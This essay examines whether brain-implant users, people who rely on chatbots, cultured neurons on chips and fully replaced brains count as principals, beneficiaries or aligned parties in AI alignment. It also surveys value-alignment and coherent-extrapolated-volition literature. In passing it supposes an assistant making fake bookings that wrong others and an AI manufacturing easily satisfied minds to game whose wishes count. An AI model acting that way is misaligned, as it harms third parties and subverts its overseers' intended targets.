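# Cyborgs and hybrid human-machine agents as subjects of AI alignment

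## What alignment assumes about humans and machines, and what a hybrid agent is

AI alignment is the field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems behave as people want them to, or as they ought to. Accounts of it usually describe a machine that should act in keeping with humans' wishes, interests and values. A hybrid of human and machine is neither wholly one nor wholly the other. Surgeons have put electrodes into the brains of paralysed people so that they can move a cursor by thinking. Other people, without surgery, run most of their decisions past a chatbot, and laboratories grow living human neurons on computer chips. Should any of these count as a human whom AI has to serve, a machine that has to serve humans, or both? Few authors have put the question in those words, and most of the relevant arguments come from writers who had ordinary people and computers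 in mind.

### Principals, beneficiaries and aligned parties

The *alignment target* is whatever an AI system should conform to. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper from DeepMind, lists six candidates. Suppose Marta asks her AI shopping assistant for "20 lemons" when she means 2. An assistant aligned with her *instructions* orders 20, while one aligned with her *expressed intentions* orders 2. If the target is her *revealed preferences*, meaning what her behaviour shows she likes, the assistant also adds the wine she has bought every evening this month. If the target is her *informed preferences*, meaning what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, it may leave the wine out. Her *interest*, or well-being, is what is objectively good for her, whatever she would say about it. The sixth target is *values*, meaning what the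 assistant morally ought to do, as defined by a person or a society. An assistant aligned with values would not steal the wine even if theft were in Marta's interest.

Gabriel finds fault with each of the first five on its own. For example, people can prefer things that harm them, or want less because they are used to having little. He favours principles that combine some direction by the user with objective limits on what the system may do.

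Marta's four-year-old son is allergic to peanuts. He has never typed a word to the assistant, but whichever target one picks, the assistant would fail him if it put peanut butter in the basket. This example involves three roles. A *principal* is a party whose instructions or values help to set the target, as Marta's do. A *beneficiary* is a party whose interests the system must respect, whether or not that party helps to set the target. The boy is a beneficiary, and so is Marta, since she eats the food too. The *aligned party* is the system whose behaviour should conform to the target, which here is the assistant. Any party that fills at least one of these roles is a *subject of alignment*, so the term is of little use unless one also says which role is meant.

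With a brain implant, Marta could write the order by imagining finger movements, which software would turn into characters. She might mean 2 while the screen shows 20. The definitions of the roles do not settle whether the software is part of Marta or a separate machine. If it is part of her, the principal has made a slip, and the assistant should treat the extra zero like any typing error. If it is separate, it is itself an aligned party, and it failed her before the assistant received anything.

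### Where the standard accounts draw the line

Gabriel's paper is old by the standards of the field, but it shows the usual division clearly because he writes it into his definitions. He contrasts the biological intelligence of living organisms with artificial intelligence, which he treats as a property of computer systems and models. His discussion of alignment targets then concentrates on cases with one person and one artificial agent. He is far less strict about who benefits, and asks whether the interests of people not yet born, animals and other sentient life should count. A hybrid could presumably be a beneficiary in his account by being sentient, but it could not be an aligned party if any part of it were alive, because he limits that role to non-living systems.

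Later work has mostly refined the human side. One refinement is the idea of a *constituency*, the person or group by whose standards a system is judged to be aligned or not. Individual alignment takes a single user as the constituency, and collective alignment takes a community or society at large. The same act can meet one standard and fail the other. If Marta's assistant secures the last delivery slot of the day by making ten fake bookings, it has served Marta, who may even approve of the trick, but wronged the neighbours. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar dimension, audience, with four sizes: mass, public, small-group and dyadic. Even the smallest size assumes a pair, and it is hard to say whether there is one when the model is a working part of the person whose standards it is judged by.

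*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) is the most developed treatment of the question "aligned with whom?" LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework, which economists use to study what goes wrong when one party delegates a task to another that may have different aims or know things the first does not. He defines the value alignment problem as one that can arise whenever a human principal delegates to an AI agent and their objectives differ or they have unequal information. Misalignment varies along three axes: objectives, information and principals. The *principals axis* describes how many relevant human actors there are and how much they differ. LaCroix sorts these actors into shareholders, who build, sell, regulate or use the system, and stakeholders, whom the system affects. The two groups overlap, and he expects the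 worst problems where they don't.

On his account, then, a system can be called aligned only relative to particular principals. A model may suit one principal well and another badly, and the overlap between what all humans specifically want shrinks to nothing as one adds people. He counts stakeholders as principals whether or not anyone consults them, so the boy with the allergy is a principal as well as Marta. For hybrids, it is useful to distinguish having a stake from giving instructions, because a being might have interests worth protecting but no settled wishes for a system to follow.

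LaCroix allows the identity of the principal to change with the context, which helps his framework accommodate unusual cases. But every principal on the axis is human and every agent is an AI system, and one step of his argument depends on this. He points out that when humans delegate to humans, both parties have values of their own, whereas an AI agent has no inherent values, only an objective function that somebody programmed. He uses this difference to explain why imperfectly specified goals can create the problem by themselves in the AI case, while conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for it in the economic case. A worker whose implant helps make decisions would bring both inherent values and a programmed objective to a delegated task. LaCroix's framework describes each separately but gives no rule for an agent that has both.

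### Conitzer's ants and the "no cyborgs" assumption

Gabriel and LaCroix draw the line without defending it, whereas the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer says he draws it deliberately. His chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* is about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than us in every area. He assumes for the sake of argument that such an AI would follow our instructions and asks whether we could give it any sensible ones. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never have imagined, so he uses an analogy. He supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that humans do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts.

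A series of fictional memoirs by ant-aligned humans then describes arrangements that each go wrong in a different way. Humans who stick to tasks that ants understand build bridges and spear anteaters, but cannot help in an epidemic. Humans who may do anything and are rewarded for killing anteaters start anteater farms to have more to kill. If the humans may study disease but may only take actions that ants can recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. If they may do anything except alter the sacred Ant Hill, they fill the galaxy with laboratories to defend one species on one planet. In the seventh and last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand, and has decided, amid controversy, that some ants would probably like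 to travel at close to the speed of light.

One of Conitzer's ground rules for his scenarios is a "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption. It excludes the possibility that we "merge with AI" and become cyborgs in a cognitive sense. More generally, AI doesn't enhance anybody's cognition except as a tool that people communicate with in roughly the ordinary ways, and humans and ants stay physically about as they are today. In a footnote, he also excludes creating cyborgs from what he means by "alignment", along with emulating human brains and persuading everyone not to build superintelligence yet.

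Conitzer does not say what role the assumption plays in his argument, but one can infer it from two places in the chapter. The first is the seventh memoir, where the Council has to guess because talking to ants about spaceships is hopeless. If cyborg ants were allowed, the Council could give one ant the missing concepts and ask her. Conitzer comes close to this idea when he doubts whether the Council's question means anything. He writes that to comprehend such options, "the ants would have to be different from what they are", and a cyborg ant would be different in that way.

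The second place is Conitzer's reply to the objection that superintelligent AI may not be so far beyond us, because human understanding can keep growing through language, culture and help from AI. In that case, we could still usefully weigh in on decisions. Conitzer answers that this would require that nothing significant lies beyond what humans can learn to understand, and he sees no reason to be confident of that. After a century, people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. Here he reminds the reader of his assumption that brains stay roughly as they are. Without it, he could not treat the limits of the present human brain as permanent, and he would have to argue that no enhancement could close the gap.

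Conitzer would probably lose less than it seems by dropping the assumption that ants stay as they are. An enhanced ant might report that a fast spaceship would be lovely, but this settles what ants want only if her wishes still count as an ant's. The humans who designed her enhancement could have built in the answer they preferred, and an unenhanced colony might decline to be bound by her. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a chapter that already covers a lot, but it limits Conitzer's pessimistic result to creatures that stay as they are.

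He admits in another footnote that the boundary is vague, since it may not be clear when we should consider AI to have enhanced a human. A person who moves a cursor with a brain implant probably passes his test, because the implant gives her no new powers of understanding. Someone who lets a chatbot do her thinking also passes, because chatting is ordinary communication, even though her decisions may depend on AI far more than the implant user's do.

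### Cyborgs and hybrid agents

"Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism". Manfred Clynes, a scientist and inventor, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, coined the term in 1960 in a magazine article about space travel, "Cyborgs and Space". They proposed that engineers adapt the traveller's body to space instead of carrying an earthly environment there. Devices would keep the body's chemistry in balance without the traveller's conscious attention, leaving the traveller free to think and explore. They illustrated the idea with a laboratory rat that had a small osmotic pump under its skin, which fed a chemical into its body at a slow, steady rate. Clynes and Kline valued such devices because they would work without any decision by the wearer, unlike the consciously controlled metal arm of the later popular image of the cyborg.

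In the stricter sense, a cyborg is an agent that began as a living organism and has artificial parts joined to its body. People use the word loosely when they call anyone with a smartphone a cyborg, and Conitzer uses it loosely in a different way with his "cognitive sense".

*Hybrid agent* is the wider term. The most explicit definition comes from Ofner and Stober (2018), in *Hybrid Active Inference*, a theoretical paper on joining a human and a machine-learning system into a single thinking agent. It builds on active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, according to which organisms constantly predict what their senses will report and work to reduce "surprise", the mismatch between prediction and report. They can do so by revising the prediction or by acting on the world until the prediction comes true. Ofner and Stober define a hybrid active inference agent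 by four conditions:

- It consists of at least one natural (human) part and one artificial part.
- A shared embodiment, and a place in the same environment, couple the parts internally.
- Both parts process information mainly by active inference.
- The two processes can inform each other and share cognitive resources through feedback in both directions.

The machine part receives the same sights and sounds as the human, along with the human's brain signal, which it treats as one more sensory input to predict. To predict how a brain will respond to a sound, it has to build an internal model of the sound and the brain together. As the model improves, the machine part can rely more on the brain's representations of the world and less on its microphones and cameras, and it comes to treat the human's perceptions and actions as its own. Feedback from the machine to the human must be possible,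 but it doesn't have to be continuous. Invasive electrodes aren't required, and Ofner and Stober suggest starting with EEG, which records brain activity through the scalp.

Ofner and Stober also make a claim that matters for alignment, though they do not present it that way. The designer of an artificial active inference agent normally has to decide what the agent should expect, which amounts to giving it goals. They argue that nobody needs to do this for the hybrid, because its machine part is fused with the human's expectations, beliefs and intentions. If that were right, the machine would get its goals from the human it is joined to. But the paper proposes such an agent without testing one, and a system can learn to predict someone's intentions without adopting them. Ofner and Stober themselves suggest that the machine part might carry on autonomously executing what it has learned.

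Four conditions are also too many for a general definition. The third ties the definition to one theory of the brain, and the fourth excludes any system with no return path from the machine to the person. Earlier in the paper, Ofner and Stober use a looser term, "hybrid cognition", for any cognitive processing that involves two functionally separable subsystems, whether or not a physical link joins them. A workable definition close to that one is that a hybrid agent is an agent whose perception, thinking or action depends on biological and artificial parts working together. Under this definition, every cyborg is a hybrid agent, but a person and a chatbot can also form one without the person being a cyborg.

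### Four ways in which hybrids differ

So wide a definition takes in very unlike things, and four differences among them bear on the roles of principal, beneficiary and aligned party.

**Where the artificial part sits.** *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews devices that penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface, or sit in a vein of the brain. A *brain-computer interface*, or BCI, is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads brain activity, alters it, or does both. The artificial part can also be outside the body, as with a cap on the scalp, a phone, or a language model on a server in another country. Location affects how easily someone can take the part away and how much its removal harms the person, but it is a poor guide to how much of the person's thinking involves the part. According to the extended mind thesis, even a tool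 outside the brain can be literally part of a person's mind.

Devices also differ in whether they only read the brain or also alter it. A device that only reads must interpret what a person wants. It can get her wrong, but she can look at the screen and object. Electrical stimulation acts on the brain tissue that produces her wishes and objections. Tu treats stimulation as an additional exposure for reasons of medical safety. It also matters for alignment, because a device that can change a person's wishes can make them fit its own behaviour. The two kinds of device can't always be told apart by their hardware. A patient of the German company CorTec received an implant to support his recovery of movement after a stroke, then used the same implant and electrodes to control a computer by thought. According to Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, the company's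 chief executive believes this is the first documented case of one implant delivering both therapeutic stimulation and computer control in one patient. "Read-only" may therefore describe a device's current settings, which someone can change.

Even a read-only device affects its user through what she sees. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French enthusiast site's digest of announcements by Elon Musk's implant company, relays the company's description of how people learn to use its device. At first they move the cursor by trying to move a hand. Within minutes they stop thinking about the hand, and the cursor goes where they want it.

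Hybrid agents differ in whether the device learns. A pacemaker-like device with fixed settings does not change with use, but a decoder that retunes itself to the user's brain signal does, and the user changes too. LaCroix's information axis concerns agents whose inner workings their principals cannot observe. It applies here within one person, because a user can no more inspect her decoder's parameters than a bank customer can inspect a credit-scoring model. When the user and the decoder both learn, each also adapts to the other's mistakes, so a record of what they did together is weaker evidence of what the person alone would have done.

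**Who owns and updates it.** An implant, unlike a biological hand, comes with a manufacturer, a clinic and software that somebody else maintains. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site, lists timely repair and service when a device fails among the things the field has yet to demonstrate. It also describes plans for a national centre to pool brain-signal data, partly so that better algorithms can spare each patient repeated training and adjustment. This would help patients, but it would also mean that the part of a person that turns her intentions into actions had been trained on strangers' data and would change when its maintainers released a new version. In LaCroix's terms, the user is both a shareholder, since she uses the product, and the stakeholder with most to lose. He says of predictive policing that the communities it affects most have the least access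 to correcting the model. An implant user whose decoder only the company can modify is in a similar position, except that the model also helps express what she wants.

### Five test cases

Five cases cover most of the ground between an ordinary human and an ordinary machine. Four of them exist.

| Case | Where the artificial part sits | Reads or alters the brain | What learns | Who controls updates |
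|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a read-only implant | In, on or beside the brain | Reads | The user, and usually the decoder | Mostly maker and clinic |
| Person with a closed-loop implant | Electrodes in or on the brain | Both | Varies; some devices only adjust within preset limits | Mostly maker and clinic |
| Person who decides through an AI assistant | Phone or remote server | Neither; it works through words | The user, and the model when its company retrains it | The AI company |
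| Cultured human neurons on a chip | Around the living part | Both | The neurons, and possibly the software | The laboratory or company |
| Person whose brain is replaced part by part | Eventually everywhere | Takes the brain's place | Every part, if it is to do what neurons do | Open |

The *person with a read-only implant* is the best documented. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the neck, received the first device from Neuralink, the company Musk founded in 2016, in January 2024. Flexible threads carry electrodes into the brain, a unit in the skull collects the signals, and software matches patterns of activity to intended movements and sends commands to a computer. In *The Merge*, Vance sets Arbaugh's ability to move a cursor with his mind beside Musk's belief that it is an early sign of a future in which humans and machines become one. The device is far from that. It gives Arbaugh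 an output channel, which Neuralink compares to a mouse. By the company's own figures, able-bodied people transmit about 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and several participants have reached that range. According to announcements collected by Tesla Mag, some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, one has fed himself with a robotic arm, and one uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day.

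Neuralink counted 21 participants in late January 2026. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that by November the company claimed to have more than 30 participants and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, may be eligible. The permission covers only the trial, and the implant remains experimental.

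China is further along on both counts. In mid-November 2026, about 120 people there had a BCI that had been implanted for more than a month, according to Hong Bo, chief scientist at the Lingang Laboratory, as reported by 科技区角. Regulators had approved a system from Neuracle in March, and the article calls it the first invasive BCI to reach the market anywhere. The system reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove that lets people with certain injuries to the spinal cord in the neck grasp objects. Doctors had written twelve commercial prescriptions for it.

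The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI's *اختراق أدمغة البشر يتحوّل إلى واقع... وما سيحدث قريباً لا يُصدَّق!* cites a *Financial Times* figure of fewer than 200 people worldwide. This is consistent with the separate counts of 120 in China, about 30 for Neuralink and the ten patients whom the American company Synchron had reported a year earlier, which total about 160. The sum is rough because the counts date from different months and China's covers several teams using different devices. Tu cautions that the published studies have small groups of participants that sometimes overlap, so adding up their participants may count the same person twice. Numbers like these don't support confident conclusions about how long-term use affects people.

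The *person with a closed-loop implant* has a device that reads the brain and adjusts its own stimulation without waiting for the user to decide. Responsive stimulators for epilepsy are the established example. They detect the electrical pattern of an oncoming seizure and respond with brief pulses, which the patient usually does not feel. Newer versions of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease raise and lower their output as the brain's rhythms change. The figure of fewer than 200 excludes people with these implants because it counts only devices that turn neural activity into digital commands. Doctors have implanted responsive stimulators in thousands of patients since the 2010s, so this kind of hybrid is far more common, though less famous. Clynes and Kline would also have recognised it. It is the harder of the two implants for alignment because the device is designed to act on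 its principal without first getting the principal's approval.

The *person who decides through an AI assistant* is the most important case in practice because it requires no brain surgery. She asks a language model which job to take or how to answer her sister, and mostly does what it suggests. She counts as a hybrid agent to the extent that her decisions depend on the two working together, so that without the assistant she would decide differently or hardly at all. Someone who occasionally asks for a recipe is a person using a tool, but the boundary between the two cases is unclear.

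Researchers can also grow *cultured human neurons on a chip*, placing the cells on electrodes and exchanging signals with them. In some experiments, the cells' activity has steered a simple video game. The result is a hybrid agent, if it is an agent at all, but not a cyborg, because it did not begin as an organism to which machine parts were added. It also fits neither side of Gabriel's contrast between living and computerised intelligence. People build it and set its tasks, as they do with an aligned party, yet it consists partly of the tissue that makes humans candidates for the other two roles.

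The last case is hypothetical. Surgeons replace a person's brain part by part, each time with a device that does the same work as the tissue it replaces, until no neurons remain. At the start, she is a principal and a beneficiary by anyone's standards. At the end, her brain consists entirely of computer systems, which is where Gabriel's definition locates artificial intelligence. She was a hybrid agent only in between, and no single operation seems to be the one that should have changed her classification from principal and beneficiary to artificial intelligence.

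## Which properties qualify a hybrid to set the target or be protected by it

If surgeons replace a woman's brain part by part, she stops being a principal or a beneficiary only if she loses the property that made her one. That property could be membership in the human species, the ability to feel, the mental capacities of a person, or a role such as user of an AI system. Ordinary adults have all four, so everyday cases don't require choosing between them. Some hybrids have only some of them, so whether they qualify depends on which property matters.

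Moral philosophers have mostly studied the related question of who has *moral status*. According to Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, a being has moral status when its interests matter morally for its own sake, so any justification for harming it must take the harm into account. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* separates moral patients, towards whom society has responsibilities, from moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly and may be held accountable for it. A beneficiary is roughly a moral patient, but a principal is not quite a moral agent, because many responsible adults have no say in how a given AI system behaves. A beneficiary needs only interests, while a principal also needs wishes that a system could follow, so the same test may not work for both roles.

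### Being human

The most detailed defence of a human-only rule is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which suggests that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would model each person's mind in whatever detail it needed. It would estimate how that person's wishes would change with new knowledge, a year to think or fifty more years of growing up, and act only where the results for different people agree.

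The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose minds go into this calculation. Yudkowsky's base is the billions of humans alive when the calculation starts. In this report's terms, those humans are the principals, and any other creature becomes a beneficiary only if they, on reflection, want it to be one. Yudkowsky leaves those humans to decide whether chimpanzees should join the base in a later round. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that may one day horrify us.

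He stops at existing humans partly out of caution. Programmers have no special wisdom, so he wants them to settle as little as possible, and a group that starts out deciding together can still vote to admit others. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later web page about the proposal, adds several arguments against including all mammals from the start:

- It would set in stone a judgement that people might reject after more thought. If they would come to care about mammals, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway.
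- Extrapolated animals might have alien preferences. They could outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals.
- People disagree about animals. Someone who cares about them should spend some of her own influence on protecting them, as others do for their causes, instead of having the programmers build her view in.
- Animals do not sponsor the project and cannot withdraw their support from it, whereas "everyone alive" is a simple boundary on which people could settle without a fight.

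Very young children, uncontacted tribes and people frozen in the hope of revival can't withdraw support either. Arbital still includes them because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems callous, they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence.

Neither text says whether an implant could remove someone from the base, but it is hard to see how it would. The two implant users and the person who relies on an AI assistant are existing humans. *Everyday Cyborgs*, an article on law and medical devices, describes people with pacemakers and artificial limbs simply as persons, and raises doubts only about the legal standing of the devices.

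The woman with the replaced brain is a harder case, because a biologist might no longer call her brain human. Yet almost every reason on the Arbital page applies to her. She can protest and withdraw her support, she will live in the future that the AI shapes, and her relatives would take offence if she lost her place. These reasons support a boundary around the people who now take part in human society, which usually, but not always, coincides with a boundary around human tissue.

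Human neurons grown on a chip have human genes but no place in society. They also raise a difficulty that Yudkowsky noticed in infants. An AI that extrapolates a being's wishes has to start from that being's present judgement about what would be wiser or better, and a six-month-old has no such judgement and no goal of growing up. If the AI extrapolated her wishes in isolation, it might turn her into a very powerful infant instead of an adult, so Yudkowsky relies on other people's wishes to guide her towards adulthood. A cell culture offers even less to start from, and it has no normal adulthood that anybody could wish for it.

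Critics object that the line is arbitrary. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, questions why the base should leave out animals, the dead and people who might have existed, and concludes that whoever draws the line has already put their own values into the process. A reader's comment on the Arbital page illustrates the objection with five people who disagree about whose wishes should count. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, Bob for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, and Dennis for everyone who has ever lived. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight given to future generations. The commenter adds that equal weight is an odd choice if the aim is to avoid a fight, because it takes influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

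Yudkowsky could reply that the process must start from some base, and that the safest base is one whose members can enlarge it. But this protects outsiders only if the members would want to enlarge it, and he concedes that they might not. He imagines a majority that, even after reflection, lets anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent sentient beings, because the rule would not harm the voters. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to forbid it in advance, because programmers who decided the outcome would be taking over the world. At most, he would let one person look at the result and choose whether to switch the system off.

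### Being sentient

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret thinks the possibility that humans would neglect other sentient beings is reason enough to change whose wishes the AI extrapolates. He compares Yudkowsky's proposal to an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. The executive might, on reflection, care about everyone equally, but nobody would accept the arrangement on that hope, because everyone else's interests would count only as far as the executive cared about them. Moret argues that animals and possible digital minds are in the same position under Yudkowsky's proposal. Their position may be worse, since people care less about beings unlike themselves. He cites factory farming as evidence of how people treat animals.

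His alternative extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad conscious experiences. Future beings are included once they exist. A being need only have a "non-negligible chance" of being sentient, because an action with some chance of causing harm is worse than an otherwise equal action with none.

Under this rule, the people with implants and the person with the AI assistant qualify as they did before. The artificial part matters only if it changes what they can feel. The woman with the replaced brain qualifies if there is a fair chance that her devices preserve feeling, and she does not have to convince a sceptic. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (2026) supports the general idea that the material is irrelevant. It argues that if consciousness means subjective experience, being a moral patient plausibly depends on that experience and not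 on the physical body.

Whether cultured neurons qualify depends on the evidence that they have the relevant properties. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, published an experiment in the journal *Neuron* that became known as DishBrain. They grew about 800,000 cortical neurons, from human stem cells or from mice, on an array of electrodes and connected the array to a simplified version of *Pong*. Electrical stimulation in one region of the array signalled the ball's position, and the activity of the cells in other regions moved the paddle.

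Instead of a reward in the usual sense, the cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Friston, whose theory of active inference underlies Ofner and Stober's hybrid agent, was a co-author. His theory implies that the neurons should come to avoid misses because the stimulation that follows them is unpredictable. Average rallies became longer within about five minutes of play, while control cultures without this feedback did not improve in the same way. The cells still missed often, but their activity had changed in response to the consequences of hits and misses.

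The title of Kagan's paper claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience". His team meant that they respond to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is far weaker than having good or bad experiences. In 2023 Fuat Balci and many other researchers replied in the same journal that the results did not justify talk of intelligence or sentience. Kagan's team defended its use of the terms. The dispute was partly about words, but the definition matters here because Moret's rule requires sentience in the stronger sense, and the neurons could learn to return a ball more often without feeling anything.

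The number of neurons doesn't settle it either. A honeybee's brain has roughly a million, not many more than the culture, and Moret cites strong evidence of sentience in many invertebrates. But the culture is a thin layer of cells that lacks the elaborate structure of a bee's brain and has no body to regulate. The chance that the DishBrain cultures felt anything is probably very low. Moret does not say how low a chance has to be before it is negligible, so his rule can't be applied to them until someone sets a threshold.

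The question now applies to commercial products. In 2025, Cortical Labs announced the CL1, priced at about $35,000 a unit, whose built-in life-support system can keep human neurons alive for up to six months. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out remote access to small clusters of living human neurons. Moret lists features that make digital minds easier to harm on a huge scale than humans: they are easy to copy, a population of them can suffer without anyone's continued attention, and observers may not know that they suffer. Cultured neurons clearly share the last feature, but they do not yet share the first two, because somebody has to grow and feed every culture.

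Moret's argument supports making sentient beings beneficiaries much better than it supports making them principals. He wants to prevent harm, and he proposes extrapolating everyone's wishes as the most reliable way to do so. A human or a dog may have many wishes to extrapolate. By his own account, though, every sentient being wants at least to have good experiences and avoid bad ones, and a sentient cell culture would want nothing more. A system could respect that interest by never causing the culture to suffer, without giving it influence over anything else. Yudkowsky would object that this builds in exactly the kind of fixed rule that programmers get wrong, but such a rule seems a smaller risk than giving cell cultures influence over the future.

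Principals can also be manufactured. Moret considers an AI that had to satisfy all the beings who would exist after its next action. It could create vast numbers of minds that are very easy to satisfy, and then serve those. He therefore has the AI consult only the beings that already exist at each moment. They would know that any new beings would be consulted in turn, and would not want to be outnumbered. This may restrain the AI, but it would not stop a company from growing or copying a million minds before the AI is switched on, and a rule that counts each sentient being as a principal gives the company a reason to do so.

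Moret also considers whether predators or other animals might bring violent wishes into the base, and replies that the wishes of their potential victims would weigh far more heavily. Whether they would depends on how the system combines wishes. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a bargaining scheme in which every member would have an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks failed. If 1% of members sincerely wanted to create hell for the rest, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand control of everything in return for not doing it. Outnumbering this group would not protect the victims, so admitting members carelessly could do great harm.

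Moret claims that there are very strong reasons in favour of his base, but that other reasons could still outweigh them. He does not conclude that anyone should try to carry out his proposal. A system built to create and care for many digital minds might misjudge their suffering because of a small error, and powerful people who want a human-only base might react in ways that leave animals worse off.

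### Having the capacities of a person

A different approach is to ask what a being can do with its mind. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, apply this test to advanced AI. They think that alignment by control alone becomes inadequate once an AI system plausibly counts as a *subject*, a thinking and acting self with aims of its own. People would then have to negotiate with it. They borrow three conditions from an account of AI personhood by Ward and add three more:

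- *Agency*: it acts intentionally, in pursuit of goals and for reasons.
- *Theory of mind*: it treats others as having beliefs and intentions of their own.
- *Self-awareness*: it can observe and reflect on what goes on inside it.
- *Independent and normative thought*: it thinks for itself, and can develop norms and make them its own.
- *Identity*: it has inner continuity over time.
- *First-person epistemic authority*: it can describe its own mental states accurately without having to look for evidence, as a person knows that she is in pain.

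Mossakowski and Grass have AI in mind, but none of their conditions depends on what the agent is made of. A person with a read-only implant easily meets them. The last condition is harder to judge for a person with the closed-loop implant. Suppose its stimulation, which she can't feel, makes her calmer. She can still report accurately that she is calm, though she may be wrong about why. Authority over one's own mental states does not include authority over their causes, and people without implants are often wrong about those too. She remains a subject, although an AI system that learns from her reports would benefit from data on what the device was doing at the time.

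Letting a chatbot make most of her decisions should not disqualify a person as a principal. The condition of independent thought concerns what she is able to do, and she could presumably decide for herself if the service went down. If years of reliance had eroded that ability, a strict reading of the condition would disqualify her. The company would then face fewer constraints because it had made its customers less capable, which is a good reason not to adopt the strict reading.

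The DishBrain cultures have agency in a very thin sense at most, and they meet none of the other conditions. The woman with the replaced brain meets all six for as long as the devices do the work of the neurons they replaced. *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology* reasons similarly about genetic engineering, arguing that if a change leaves intact the capacities essential to moral status, there is no reason to think the status has changed. It also warns that describing human behaviour in the language of machines can weaken the view of that behaviour that makes moral status credible. That risk seems greater for a person whose speech passes through a decoder.

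In *Cyborgs and moral identity*, Gillett (2006) imagines that his own brain works with the support of intelligent technology and asks how others should treat him as a result. His case covers both external and implantable technology, so it is well suited to a test of capacities, which would treat a memory aid in the skull and one in a pocket alike if they supported the same abilities.

It seems natural to use capacities only to decide who can act as a principal, and to let sentience decide who is a beneficiary. Infants fail several of the six conditions, as do many people with advanced dementia, so if the conditions decided who is a beneficiary, an AI system could ignore a baby's pain, which is absurd. *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology* notes that many ethical theories require a moral agent to be able to step back from her own interests and assess them in the light of other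 people's. This capacity is a suitable test for principals, since a being that has it can also correct an instruction that she regrets. Those who lack it would still be protected, and a parent or guardian could give instructions for them.

Even for principals, the qualifying properties are hard to prove. Mossakowski and Grass admit that nobody can verify first-person authority from outside, and they suggest relying on signs such as leading a group to a shared goal, handling ethical dilemmas not covered by training, or cooperating consistently in varied settings. With hybrids, these signs can lead observers to underestimate or overestimate a person's capacities. A person who is fully paralysed may have every capacity on the list but be unable to show any of them until she receives an implant. If the implant fails, she can no longer show them, though her mind has not changed. Someone with an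 AI assistant may give a good answer to a new dilemma because the assistant wrote it. This shows that the pair can reason about norms, but it is weak evidence that the person can do so alone.

Mossakowski and Grass accept that people will have to act in a "grey area". They propose increasing an AI system's protection and personal rights as the signs that it has a personality become clearer, and granting it full status at some point. This gradual approach suits beneficiaries fairly well, because something can be given more or less care. It is harder to see what being 40% of a principal would mean, because a system given an instruction has to either carry it out or refuse.

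### Occupying a role

AI companies cannot wait for a theory of personhood, so in practice they use roles to decide whose instructions a model should follow and whose interests it should serve. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, *operators* (the companies and individuals that build products on Claude), and *users* (those who interact with Claude in the conversation). Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their position in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so another AI agent can be a user.

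OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, is similar. In the 2025 versions, how much authority an instruction has depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, an application's developer or the user. Text from any other source, such as a web page or a quoted document, has no authority by default, even if a human wrote it.

This is the easiest of the four rules to apply to hybrids, since it doesn't require anyone to look inside them. If Marta orders her lemons through a brain implant, whatever the implant types is the user's message. The woman with the replaced brain is still a user after the last operation. The person who decides through an AI assistant is that assistant's user, and when the two write to somebody else's AI system, they count together as one user of that system. A closed-loop stimulator doesn't hold a conversation, so it has no users in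 this sense. The patient and the clinic are jointly its principals, because the patient consents to the device and the clinic sets its limits.

The rule would also count a culture of neurons as a user, by position alone, if an engineer converted its firing into text and sent that text to a chatbot. This would be harmless in most cases, since the text would be gibberish, but it shows that an entity can have a role through which it could express wishes without having any wishes.

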